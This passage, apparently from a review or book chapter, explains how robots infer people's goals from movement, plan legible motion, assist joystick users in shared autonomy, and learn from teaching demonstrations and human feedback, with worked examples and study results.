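In a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, the robot moved among up to five people who walked between randomly chosen goals. With five people and 21 possible goals, it updated its forecasts 11 times a second and travelled at 0.7 metres per second on average. With a different planner and two people, it reached 1.1 metres per second.

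At first the robot was too cautious because the forecasts for several people covered most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues fixed this by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera saw standing still, which narrows the forecast but could make the robot late to react when that person sets off. They blame near-misses in the trials on tracking errors and on mismatches between the model and the people, and suggest adding safety margins based on the largest error the robot could make in following its planned path. Fast prediction alone doesn't ensure safety, and the trials don't show how often a robot with a slower or simpler predictor would have come as close to someone.

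### Counting one path several times

The odds of 7.4 to 1 for the shopper also depend on the assumption that the two goals have equally many good routes. The noisily rational formula gives every route a share of the probability, so the number of routes listed matters as well as their length. Suppose a person can pass a table on the left or the right, and both ways are 10 metres long. With one route listed on each side, the formula gives each side 50%. If the planning software happens to list three routes on the left, a few centimetres apart, and still one on the right, the left side gets 75%.

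A second cup of the same tea causes the same problem, but a designer can easily notice it. A floor has endless slightly different paths, and the software has to choose some of them. Lu and colleagues' robot has a similar weakness because it predicts each step from 96 combinations of speed and direction. Adding more slow speeds to that list would make it predict slower walking, even if nothing about the person had changed.

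The same error affects inferences about goals. Suppose the software lists the three left-hand routes and one right-hand route for goal A, but one route on each side for goal B. It then assigns a 75% probability of passing on the left to someone heading for A, and 50% to someone heading for B. The robot therefore treats passing on the left as evidence for A, with odds of 1.5 to 1, even though the side the person chose reveals nothing about their goal.

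In 2020, Bobu and colleagues proposed a fix that makes similar paths share their weight. In its simplest form, the robot divides each route's weight by the number of near-copies, including the route itself. The three left-hand routes then count for a third each, both sides go back to 50%, and the odds between A and B are even again. The designer still has to decide how similar two paths must be to count as copies. Two routes half a metre apart might be the same choice in an empty hall but different choices in a crowded one.

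### False beliefs and people who step aside

Baker and colleagues assumed the alien could see the whole maze, so its beliefs always matched the world. But real shoppers sometimes take long routes because they don't know about shorter ones. Baker and colleagues also outline a more general model, in which a person's beliefs depend on what they can see and already know, and the observer infers the person's beliefs and goals together.

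Suppose the shopper's route is 2 metres longer than the shortest route to the bakery only because she didn't take a short cut, and that half of all shoppers don't know the short cut exists. With β at 1, the route has a relative weight of exp(−2), or 0.14, for someone who knows the short cut, and 1 for someone who doesn't. The average is 0.57, so the odds that she is heading for the tills fall from 7.4 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1. This adjustment helps only if the robot has a reasonable estimate of how many people know the short cut, which it can't get from watching one walk.

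The robot may also cause the detour. If it stands in the shopper's way and she goes 2 metres round it to reach the bakery, a robot that leaves itself out of its model of her surroundings will be 88% sure that she wants the tills. The robot avoids this mistake if it treats itself as an obstacle in her planning problem, because her route is then the shortest one available. But people also respond to where they think a robot will go next. Ho and Griffiths warn engineers about such reactions, and Lu and colleagues saw people adjust their walking to the robot during the trials. They propose a solution from game theory, in which the robot would plan to reach its target without a collision even against an opponent who tries to prevent it.

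### Goals that are not on the list

All of these calculations divide the probability among goals listed in advance. Suppose the shopper is going to the toilets, which are not on the list, and her route would be a 2-metre detour if she were going to the tills and a 5-metre detour if she were going to the bakery. With β at 1, the robot will give the tills a probability of 95%. A robot that estimates β does better, because it can infer a low β from her route. If its estimate is 0.1, the probability for the tills falls to 57%. That should stop the robot from cutting across her path, but it still cannot identify her goal. The fixed-goal model of the aliens had the same limitation. It fitted people's ratings best with a low β, because it could explain a detour only as carelessness.

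Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, infer goals without a fixed list of possible goals. Their robot arm sees one to three demonstrations of a task and must repeat it with new objects in a new layout. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, suggests what the demonstrator was trying to do and writes each suggestion as a short program, such as one that puts every utensil in the pot upright, in order of size. Because the program describes objects by their properties, it also works for utensils that were not in the demonstration.

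A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would have been if the program were right. It finds other strategies that would have achieved the same result and compares their efficiency with that of the person's actions. For example, pulling a coaster closer before putting a mug on it is evidence that the person wanted the coaster moved, unless moving it made the mug easier to place.

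The planner also gives higher scores to programs that account for details of the movement. Suppose only 5% of the easy ways to put a mug on a coaster keep it upright. Someone told only to put it there would rarely keep it upright by chance, so a demonstration in which it stays upright favours, by 20 to 1, a program that requires this. After three such demonstrations, the odds are 8,000 to 1. The vision-language model receives the scores and notes on what failed, then suggests better programs.

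Like the inverse models of walking, the scoring uses the noisily rational formula, but applies it twice, once to the choice of strategy and once to the movements that carry it out. The planner also limits the problem of near-identical paths by averaging over the possible movements within a strategy instead of adding them up. Listing more movements therefore doesn't make a strategy seem more likely, although two nearly identical strategies would still count twice.

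On simulated tasks of moving shapes around a table, the method succeeded in 59% of new scenes after three demonstrations, compared with 22% for the same vision-language model without the planner's scores. When the tasks also required counting or conditions, such as moving the circles only if there was a triangle, the method's success rate fell to 24%, compared with 14% for the model without the scores.

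Zandonati and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm, using four long tidying tasks that a person had demonstrated by remote control. The method found the right program for three of the four tasks, whether it saw one demonstration or three. Its plans were right in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, they were right in 10% after three demonstrations. These figures don't count the arm's mistakes in carrying out the plans, such as missing or dropping objects.

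Four tasks are too few to estimate how often the method would infer the right goal for new people and chores, but the gap between 57% and 10% is good evidence that checking for rationality improves on a vision-language model alone. The goals don't have to come from a fixed list, but the vision-language model has to generate the right explanation, and the planner can represent only picking up, moving and placing things, so the robot could not recognise that someone was wiping the table.

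### Acting to find out what someone wants

An inverse model can't distinguish between two goals if the person would act the same way for both. If the routes to the tills and the bakery share their first 10 metres, the odds stay even over that distance, whatever the value of the rationality parameter β. The robot can wait until the routes split, or it can try to make them split sooner.

In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) built a robot that acts in ways that lead people to reveal their goals. The robot looks for critical decision points, situations where different goals call for different next actions. They tested it on cooking, with 30 recipes that share many steps. If the ingredients on the counter suit both a salad and a stew, the robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients but puts nothing in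 a bowl or pan. The person then has to decide where to put the kale, which shows whether they are making the salad or the stew.

To choose an action, the robot simulates up to four moves ahead, alternating between its own and the person's. It favours actions that are useful for many recipes and that lead the person to make a revealing choice. Because it does the general jobs first, it rarely gets in the way if its guess is wrong, and it leaves the person the jobs specific to the dish.

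Recipes took 18.7 steps on average. In simulation, the robot and its partner needed 0.70 extra steps, compared with 7.02 for a robot that always sought the most information and 11.0 for one that updated its beliefs without steering the person. The conditions were favourable, because the simulated partners followed the same kinds of recipe sequences that the robot's goal predictor had learned from. In two trials with a real arm and one of the researchers as the cook, the method took one and three extra steps, while the alternatives took between seven and ten.

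The same idea worked against an opponent in hide-and-seek. The robot showed itself so that the other player would flee towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight and watched which way the player went. In the real-world version, a researcher steered the hiding robot, and the seeking robot caught it in 27 steps on average. The seeking robot took 24 steps longer when it simply chased its opponent and 39 steps longer when it explored at random.

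The method again needs a complete list of goals, along with the ways people might pursue each one. It also assumes that people take turns with the robot, make no mistakes and never change their minds. Ghose and colleagues plan to relax these assumptions, partly by having language models suggest possible goals.

Ghose and colleagues point out that asking a person for their goal can leave the details unclear. Someone who says they want oatmeal hasn't said whether to use milk or water, which toppings to add or what to do first, and would soon tire of answering a question about each. Ghose and colleagues suggest using what people say to narrow the list of goals, then settling the details from their actions.

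## Robot movements that people can interpret

People near a robot infer its goal from how it moves, and a robot can plan its movements to make this easier. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictability from legibility, which engineers had often treated as one property. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently. When there is only one cup on a table, a straight reach is both. When two cups stand close together, a straight reach is still predictable, but an observer can't tell which cup the robot will take for much of the reach.

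### A reach towards one of two cups

Both definitions start from a cost that the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of the path. The most predictable path is the cheapest one to the goal. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) score the predictability of any path as

predictability = exp(−cost of the path)

To score legibility, the robot simulates an observer who uses inverse planning, as people did with the aliens in the maze:

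P(goal given the path so far) ∝ exp(V(start) − V(now)) × P(goal)

V is the lowest cost of reaching that goal, first from the start and then from the hand's current position. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. The legibility of the whole path is the average probability of the true goal over time:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal given the path up to time t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

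The weight f(t) can be the time remaining, so that being clear early counts for more.

Suppose two cups stand 40 centimetres in front of the robot's hand, one 5 centimetres left of centre and the other 5 centimetres right. The robot is fetching the right-hand cup, and each centimetre of movement adds a penalty of 1. It can reach straight for the cup, or swing out to 10 centimetres right of centre at the halfway point and then come back in. The table shows the probability that the simulated observer assigns to the correct cup.

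| Distance forward | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 60% | 84% |
| 20 cm | 77% | 99% |
| 30 cm | 96% | 99.7% |

Halfway along the straight path, the hand is 20.2 centimetres from the right-hand cup and 21.4 from the left-hand one, so it could still switch to the left-hand cup with little wasted effort. On the bent path, these distances are 20.6 and 25.0. Bending away from the left-hand cup makes the movement much harder to explain as a reach for that cup, and adds only 2.7 centimetres to the path. When the start and the three points in the table are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1, the bend raises legibility from 0.63 to 0.75 but lowers predictability by 93%.

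Animators exaggerate movements for similar reasons. Maximising the legibility score made Dragan and Srinivasa's robot exaggerate too, although they had not programmed it to.

### What observers expected and inferred

The researchers tested the distinction on 432 people recruited online. The participants watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two nearby objects. Those who knew the goal drew the path they expected, then rated from 1 to 7 how well each video matched it. The others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

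Ratings for the predictable path were 0.8 points higher on average. The legible path scored 6.75 on a measure that combined speed with correctness, compared with 5.73 for the predictable path and 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences were statistically significant, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in each measure. HERB's two paths may have been too similar to produce a large effect, since their legibility scores under the formula were 0.67 and 0.63.

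HERB's straight path was also no more predictable than its bent one. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, each gave a different answer. One person thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. Most people know roughly how a human arm will move, but they may not share an idea of what is efficient for an unfamiliar robot, and both formulas depend on such a shared idea.

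In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) later tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task shared by a person and a robot. The results suggested that such motion improved performance, made the collaboration more fluent, and increased people's trust in the robot.

### Too much exaggeration

According to the formula, a wider bend always makes the goal clearer, so a robot that maximised legibility alone would swing its arm out as far as it could. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited the cost of the path. They tested seven limits with 297 people, who watched a dot move towards one of two goals. Legibility rose as the limit increased to 40 on the study's own cost scale, then stayed roughly level up to the highest limit, 320.

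The widest bends seemed harmless at first because most people had stopped the video near the beginning. In a follow-up, 90 people had to watch the whole first half of a path before answering. They were more confident and more often correct with a limit of 40 than with the straight path or a limit of 320. With the highest limit, they were more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. The simulated observer can't represent that possibility because it divides all its probability between the two goals.

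### Showing which goal the robot has inferred

Some people with motor impairments steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers what they want and helps them reach it, an arrangement called shared autonomy. If a tissue and a cup lie in almost the same direction, an efficient movement towards one looks like a movement towards the other. The user can't tell whether the robot has understood, so they keep steering. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts legible motion to show the user which goal the robot has inferred.

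The robot updates the probability of each goal from the joystick movements, using a noisily rational model of a user who likes progress and dislikes effort. It then uses the same model to score its own possible movements:

clarity = log P(movement if the user wanted the inferred goal) − log P(movement if the user wanted the likeliest alternative)

Here the most likely alternative is the other goal that best explains the movement. The robot chooses the movement with the best weighted sum of clarity and closeness to the inferred goal. It scores one movement at a time instead of planning a whole path, so it can respond to the joystick 30 times a second.

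The robot also adjusts how much control the user has. The user's share starts at 60% and falls to as little as 20% as the robot becomes more certain and gets closer to the goal. At 90% certainty and close range, for example, the user has 30% of the control. If the user releases the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

Liu and colleagues first tested this with 20 people who steered a dot towards one of two goals on a screen. Halfway through, the program paused and the participants said whether the robot had understood them and which goal it had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they said it had understood in 38% of trials and named the inferred goal correctly in 54%, about what guessing would give. With a moderate weight on clarity, both figures rose to 96%, and with a higher weight they rose to 99%. The second question adds little to the first, because with only two goals, anyone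 who thinks the robot has understood will name their own goal.

Doubling the weight on clarity raised ratings of how intuitive the robot was from 6.70 to 8.35 out of 10, but ratings of the collaboration stayed at about 7. Some people found the robot too assertive.

In the second study, 15 people used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart.

| Measure | Ordinary assistance | Legible assistance |
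|---|---|---|
| Intuitiveness (1–10) | 5.08 | 8.25 |
| Collaboration (1–10) | 5.28 | 8.17 |
| Average joystick input | 19.96 | 14.50 |
| Time per reach | 9.91 s | 11.13 s |

Average joystick input fell by 27%, but each reach took 12% longer, so the total effort per reach fell by only about 18%. The reduction is probably still worth an extra 1.2 seconds per reach for someone who finds a joystick tiring.

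Neither study tested what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong goal. Liu and colleagues warn that clear and forceful assistance could make such a mistake harder for the user to ignore. The mistake could also be hard to correct, because a fully confident robot has 80% of the control near the wrong box. If the user pushes directly away at full speed, the arm will keep moving towards the box at 60% of full speed until the pushing lowers the robot's confidence. If the user lets go in surprise, the robot also gets the remaining 20% of the control.

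### Which side to pass on

People walking towards a robot care more about how to get past it than about where it is going. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked back and forth along a 2-metre-wide hallway while a wheeled robot came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot. The researchers counted a conflict as resolved once the person and the robot would pass at least 80 centimetres apart if both kept their current speed and direction.

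| What the robot's motion signalled | Conflict resolved before closest approach | Competence rating (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 4.62 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s | 5.05 |
| A passing side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 5.05 |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 5.66 |
| The passing side already emerging from both their movements | 1.63 s | 5.75 |

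The robot that signalled its destination did no better than the one that signalled nothing. The hallway has only two ends, so the most legible path to either is a straight line, which doesn't show which side the robot will pass on. The last two versions did best overall. They solve both inverse problems, because the robot infers which side the person prefers and then moves so that the person can infer which side it has chosen.

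These results don't prove that people understood the robot better. A robot that moves aside early resolves the conflict sooner even if the person never thinks about where it is going, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that signalling and making room are hard to separate. When participants were asked how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going, their answers did not differ significantly between versions.

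A second group of 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The two adaptive versions still resolved conflicts 1.78 and 2.35 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds for the robot that signalled nothing. But these distracted people no longer rated the versions differently. They may have responded to the robot's movement without working out what it meant, or they may just have benefited from the extra room.

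### Whether people read robots as they read people

Legible motion relies on people interpreting a robot's movements by looking for a sensible goal, as they do with one another. Infants do this later for machines than for people. According to *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions*, infants look ahead to the object a human hand is reaching for from about seven months, but do so for a mechanical claw only some months later. A humanoid shape may help, since the review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* describes infants who could identify a humanoid robot's goals at six and a half months. At 12 months, though, infants expected an object to appear where a person was looking but not where a robot was looking.

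Adults readily attribute goals to a humanoid robot. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) showed 90 students pictures of a person or a robot in a kitchen, with captions such as "Ellis mops the floor". The students rated the behaviour as about equally intentional, averaging 4.14 out of 7 for the person and 4.16 for the robot. They also judged most explanations of the behaviour about equally plausible for both. But they were less willing to explain the robot's behaviour by its personality, and more willing to believe that it had burned a cake or broken a glass on purpose. The students already knew from the captions what Ellis was doing, so the study doesn't show whether people can infer a robot's goal from its movements.

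People find it harder to judge what a robot knows. Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, showed people a video in which a robot watched a ball go into one of two baskets. An experimenter then drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other basket. Before the robot pointed to a basket, an eye tracker recorded which of its arms people looked at.

When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who looked at an arm in advance expected the robot to point to the old basket, as a person would. When the curtain was transparent, only 6 of 10 expected it to point to the new one, which is close to chance. People seemed unsure whether the robot could see through the transparent curtain, but the numbers are small because most of the 60 participants did not look at either arm in time.

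Other trials used robots that could see through the opaque curtain or could not see through the clear one. People predicted these robots' behavior correctly 26% of the time at first, 64% after seeing one response, and about 70% after that. Written information about what the robot could perceive helped less. People who received it were right 63% of the time, compared with 44% for those who did not, a difference that could have been due to chance.

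The legibility formula has no term for what the robot knows. If someone moves a mug while a robot is reaching for it, they need to know whether the robot has noticed. Otherwise they can't tell whether it is heading for the mug or its old position.

### When the robot's model of the observer is wrong

Some errors in the model do little harm. The bent path still helps if each centimetre counts for only a fifth as much to the observer as the robot assumes, perhaps because the observer is distracted. At the halfway point, the observer gives the correct cup a probability of 71%, compared with 56% for the straight path.

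Leaving out a goal is much worse. Suppose a third cup is 10 centimetres to the right of the one the robot is fetching, and the robot's model omits it because nobody asked for it. An observer who considers all three cups equally likely at the start would give the correct cup a 60% probability halfway along the straight path, but only 8% halfway along the bent path, where they would give the third cup 92%. Dragan and Srinivasa found that with three goals in a row, the straight path to the middle one was also the most legible.

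A robot that is uncertain which goals people have in mind should therefore exaggerate less. The limit on cost helps with this, but Dragan and Srinivasa point out that it doesn't correct the model. They suggest learning the cost from movements that the observer demonstrates. *SLOT-V* (2022) similarly learns the observer model from data, whereas earlier planners relied on models that engineers wrote by hand. The planning framework in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) also allows for an observer who sees the robot imperfectly.

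People can learn about the robot too. Dragan and Srinivasa report early results in which people predicted a robot's movements more easily after watching it, although watching helped less when the movements were unnatural. People adjusted quickly to the robots behind the curtain, so a few demonstrations before people and robots start working together may be more useful than a written description.

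The robot can also check whether the person understood its movement. If it bends its path to show that it is taking the right-hand cup and the person reaches for that cup anyway, the person may have misread the movement. Bending further could make the confusion worse, so the robot should stop or slow down and let the person go first. In shared autonomy, a user who keeps pushing against the arm gives similar evidence of a misunderstanding, and the robot should return control to them even if it still calculates that the goal it inferred is the most likely one.

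## Demonstrations given in order to teach

People also exaggerate their movements when they want someone to learn from them. An adult who shows a child how to tie a shoelace slows down, makes the loops large and repeats the difficult part. Psychologists call behaviour literal if the person acts only to do the task well, and pedagogic if they also act to show an observer what the task is. A robot that learns from demonstrations has to treat them as either literal or pedagogic, often without information about which they are.

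### Choosing a helpful example

Ho and Griffiths trace the mathematics of pedagogic behaviour to models of cooperative communication, in which a teacher picks examples and a learner interprets them. Suppose a teacher wants to teach the concept "even numbers". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit, and random draws would produce them equally often. But a learner who saw the first set would probably conclude that the teacher meant the number 2. The second set is better because it rules out more alternatives.

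Two equations describe this:

P(learner infers task from example) ∝ P(teacher gives example for task) × P(task)

P(teacher gives example for task) ∝ P(learner infers task from example)^α

The exponent α sets how selective the teacher is. At 0 the teacher picks examples at random, and as α grows the teacher approaches always picking the most informative one. Each equation depends on the other, so the calculation needs a starting point. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) starts from a noisily rational person who is doing the task without trying to teach it.

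*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the equations with a robot that watches someone walk to a goal and has to infer whether people may step on the grass. A literal person is equally likely to cross the grass or keep to the pavement if the grass is allowed, and always keeps to the pavement if it isn't. If both rules are equally likely at first, a literal robot that sees someone on the pavement gives a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 1/3, to the grass being allowed.

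A pedagogic person takes this inference into account when choosing a path. If the grass is allowed, crossing it makes the robot certain of that, while walking on the pavement leads the robot to give it a probability of only 1/3. With α = 1, the person therefore crosses the grass 75% of the time. A pedagogic robot expects this, so when it sees someone on the pavement, it lowers the probability that the grass is allowed to 1/5. Further rounds of the same reasoning lower this to 1/7, then 1/9, and eventually towards zero. In the limit, the person's path shows for certain whether the grass is allowed, and walking on the pavement means that it is forbidden.

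### Doing and showing on a coloured grid

In the main experiment by Ho and colleagues, people moved a marker across a grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Each of the other three colours, orange, purple and blue, was either safe or deducted 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. After some practice, everyone played one round with each reward function, knowing which colours were safe.

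The researchers told half the participants only to do the task. They told the others that a partner would watch their path, without seeing the points, and then use that knowledge on a different grid. The partner's points would count towards the demonstrator's bonus. The researchers recruited 60 people online and got complete data from 58, 29 in each group.

| Average per person | Doing | Showing |
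|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. People who were demonstrating it went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. An efficient route may touch only one colour and so give no information about the other two. Looping between orange and purple makes little sense unless both are safe.

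The two groups earned about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles lost them no points. Someone teaching a robot in a kitchen spends time and effort on each detour, so they may loop less. In a later experiment in *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), people lost a point for each step and could use some tiles to jump over dangerous ones. The model of a person who plans around an observer's inferences still predicted the demonstrations better than the alternative models.

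Showing also helped a learner that had no model of teaching. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program estimated the true rewards more accurately from the paths of people who were showing than from the other set of paths.

Demonstrations given in order to teach also helped human observers. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) showed the recorded paths to new people, who judged whether each colour was safe. Paths from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, which would raise an accuracy of 75% to 82%. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to teach them multiplied the odds by only 1.14, which would raise 75% to 77%. So most of the benefit came from what the demonstrator did rather than how observers interpreted it.

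### Four pairs of people and robots

A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, should learn more from a pedagogic person than a literal robot does, but it may go wrong if the person is just doing the task. Milli and Dragan asked whether it is worse to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse. They modeled the situation as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. The game is like a two-player Markov decision process that also specifies the possible reward functions and their starting probabilities. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as if alone, but in this game the person also benefits from what the robot learns and so has a reason to teach.

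Let U(person, robot) be the pair's shared payoff, such as the points they earn or the accuracy of the robot's inference. The proof has three steps:

1. The pedagogic robot is the best possible partner for the pedagogic person, so U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal).
2. The pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as the literal person does, so U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal).
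3. The literal robot is the best possible partner for the literal person, so U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

Together these imply that a literal robot with a pedagogic person never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person. This holds for any game with a shared payoff, even if the person doesn't behave optimally, as long as their attempt to teach doesn't make the outcome worse.

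The grass example gives a ranking of this kind. The table scores the robot's belief in the true rule the same way Centaur's predictions were scored, so lower scores are better.

| Person | Robot | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0.31 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.34 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.48 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.51 |

The proof is of limited use to a designer, who can choose only the robot. The two mismatched pairs, in the second and fourth rows, differ in the person as well, and most of the gap between them arises because a pedagogic person gives better demonstrations. In this example, the pedagogic robot does 0.027 better than the literal robot if the person is teaching and 0.037 worse if they are not, so it is the better choice if more than about 57% of people teach. The proof does show that the literal robot has the better worst case, which is a good reason to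 prefer it when nobody knows how people will behave.

### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the coloured-tile data. Their pedagogic robot used the 2018 model by Ho and colleagues, in which a demonstrator's reward at each step is

points + κ × (rise in the observer's belief in the true reward function)

The number κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. Ignoring discounting, the increases in the observer's belief add up to its final value minus its initial value, so a loop is worthwhile only while the observer can still learn from it.

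After each demonstration, the robot guessed which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As expected from the proof, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who were only doing the task. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, although that difference could have been due to chance. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one, so the problem lay in how real teachers differed from the model.

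Not everyone who was asked to teach did so as the pedagogic model predicts. That model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70.0% of them. Among people told just to do the task, the literal model was the better fit for 89.7%. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest acted literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

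They also tried a model in which each person chooses some moves to teach and others just to do the task. An even mix of the two fitted the group best. When every simulated person used this mix, the pedagogic robot was still 97% accurate, but when each used the mix that best fitted one real participant, its accuracy fell to 90% again. Variation between people therefore reduced accuracy more than the group's average mix would suggest.

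Even at 90%, the pedagogic robot would have beaten the literal one, so individual variation explains only part of the pedagogic robot's poor result with real people. People must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify. The mixture model predicted people's moves much better, but giving it to the pedagogic robot did not make the robot's guesses more accurate.

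The robot could instead treat the person's intention as unknown, just as it can treat β as unknown. In their 2020 analysis, Ho and colleagues simulated an observer that infers both the reward function and whether the demonstrator is trying to inform it. This observer learned more from people who were showing than from people who were not, and was more likely to conclude that they meant to teach. But the researchers did not compare this observer with a literal robot on the test that Milli and Dragan used, and the observer relies on the same kind of model of how people teach.

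### Better predictions, worse inferences

It seems odd that a model could predict people better and not help a robot infer what they want. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that it can even make the inferences worse. In kitchen terms, suppose a robot has nine recordings of people whose favourite drink it knows. The tea-lovers reached for the tea tin twice and the kettle once. The coffee-lovers reached for the kettle twice and the coffee tin four times. Two models agree about tea-lovers but disagree about coffee-lovers:

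| | Tea tin | Kettle | Coffee tin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea-lovers, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Coffee-lovers, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Coffee-lovers, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the recorded frequencies exactly. It assigns the nine reaches together a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, which is four times the probability under model 2, (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵.

Now suppose the robot has to infer each person's favourite drink from their reach, and starts with a 50% probability for each. Both models identify everyone who reached for a tin. The three reaches for the kettle decide the matter. Model 1 considers the kettle equally likely for both groups, so it gives each person's true favourite a probability of 1/2, and the product is (1/2)³ = 1/8. Under model 2, a reach for the kettle means coffee with probability 2/3. It is right about two of the three people, and the product is (1/3)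 × (2/3)² = 4/27. Since 4/27 is about 0.148 and 1/8 is 0.125, the model that predicts worse infers better. (The paper misprints the second product as (1/3)(2/3)³, which is less than 1/8 and would reverse the conclusion.)

Model 2 scores higher here only because the robot's prior is wrong. Six of the nine people preferred coffee, but the robot started from a 50% prior, and model 2's exaggerated link between coffee and the kettle happens to offset this error. With a prior of 2/3 for coffee, model 1 would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and model 2 would score 16/125 (0.128).

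Even with a correct prior, a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring goals. It may be more accurate about details unrelated to the goal, such as which hand a person uses, but less accurate than a cruder model about the few actions that distinguish one goal from another. A team that wants a robot to infer goals should therefore test it on people whose goals are known, even if its model already predicts behaviour well.

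### Praise and punishment as comments

People also teach by reacting to what a learner does. The simplest way for a robot to use praise and scolding is to treat them as positive and negative rewards and try to get the highest total. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people give feedback that would work for such a learner.

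In one experiment, people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Each of 24 dogs took a single step, and the person responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. If someone praises a dog for each step towards the house and does nothing when it steps back, a dog that wants as much praise as possible will walk back and forth forever and never go inside. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle.

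Of the 39 people in the first experiment, 36 created at least one such cycle, even by their own judgement of which combinations of treats and punishments a dog would like. One circuit along the path and back through the garden earned 1.20 on average, on a scale where the largest single reward was 1. Fifteen people mostly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, while another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. People were still biased towards using feedback as a signal in later experiments, in which they trained programs that learned from their responses.

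People's feedback on a step also depends on how the learner behaved before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had people train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles. In its first two runs, each dog walked straight through the green tiles, took a long way round, or took the best route. In the third run, every dog took the long way round. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the first step of that run at 9.8 on average if the dog had previously crossed the green tiles, and at −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

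MacGlashan and colleagues model this feedback with the advantage function:

advantage of an action = value of the action − average value of what the learner now does

Suppose the green route is worth 1, the long route 2 and the best route 3. The long route has an advantage of about +1 for a dog that nearly always takes the green route, but about −1 for a dog that nearly always takes the best route. Praise also fades as a dog improves, because a good action has no advantage once the dog always takes it.

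The fit is far from perfect. The formula predicts feedback near zero for a dog that had taken the long way all along and did so again, but people gave it −18.3, no better than the rating for the good dogs. They may have expected it to learn from the first two runs. The experiment is strong evidence that feedback depends on past behaviour, but weaker evidence that it follows this formula.

### A robot that learns from comments

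MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates whether each one turned out better or worse than expected. In COACH, the person takes the critic's place. After each action, the program adjusts the numbers that control its behaviour:

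change = step size × feedback × (gradient of the action's probability / the action's probability)

The gradient is the direction in which to adjust the program to make the action more likely. Positive feedback adjusts the program in that direction, negative feedback adjusts it in the opposite direction, and no feedback leaves it unchanged, so a trainer can stop commenting once the robot behaves well.

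People's feedback usually arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late. The researchers' robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot, made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made 6 to 24 more by the time the feedback arrived. COACH assigns the feedback to the decision made six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the decisions before that one.

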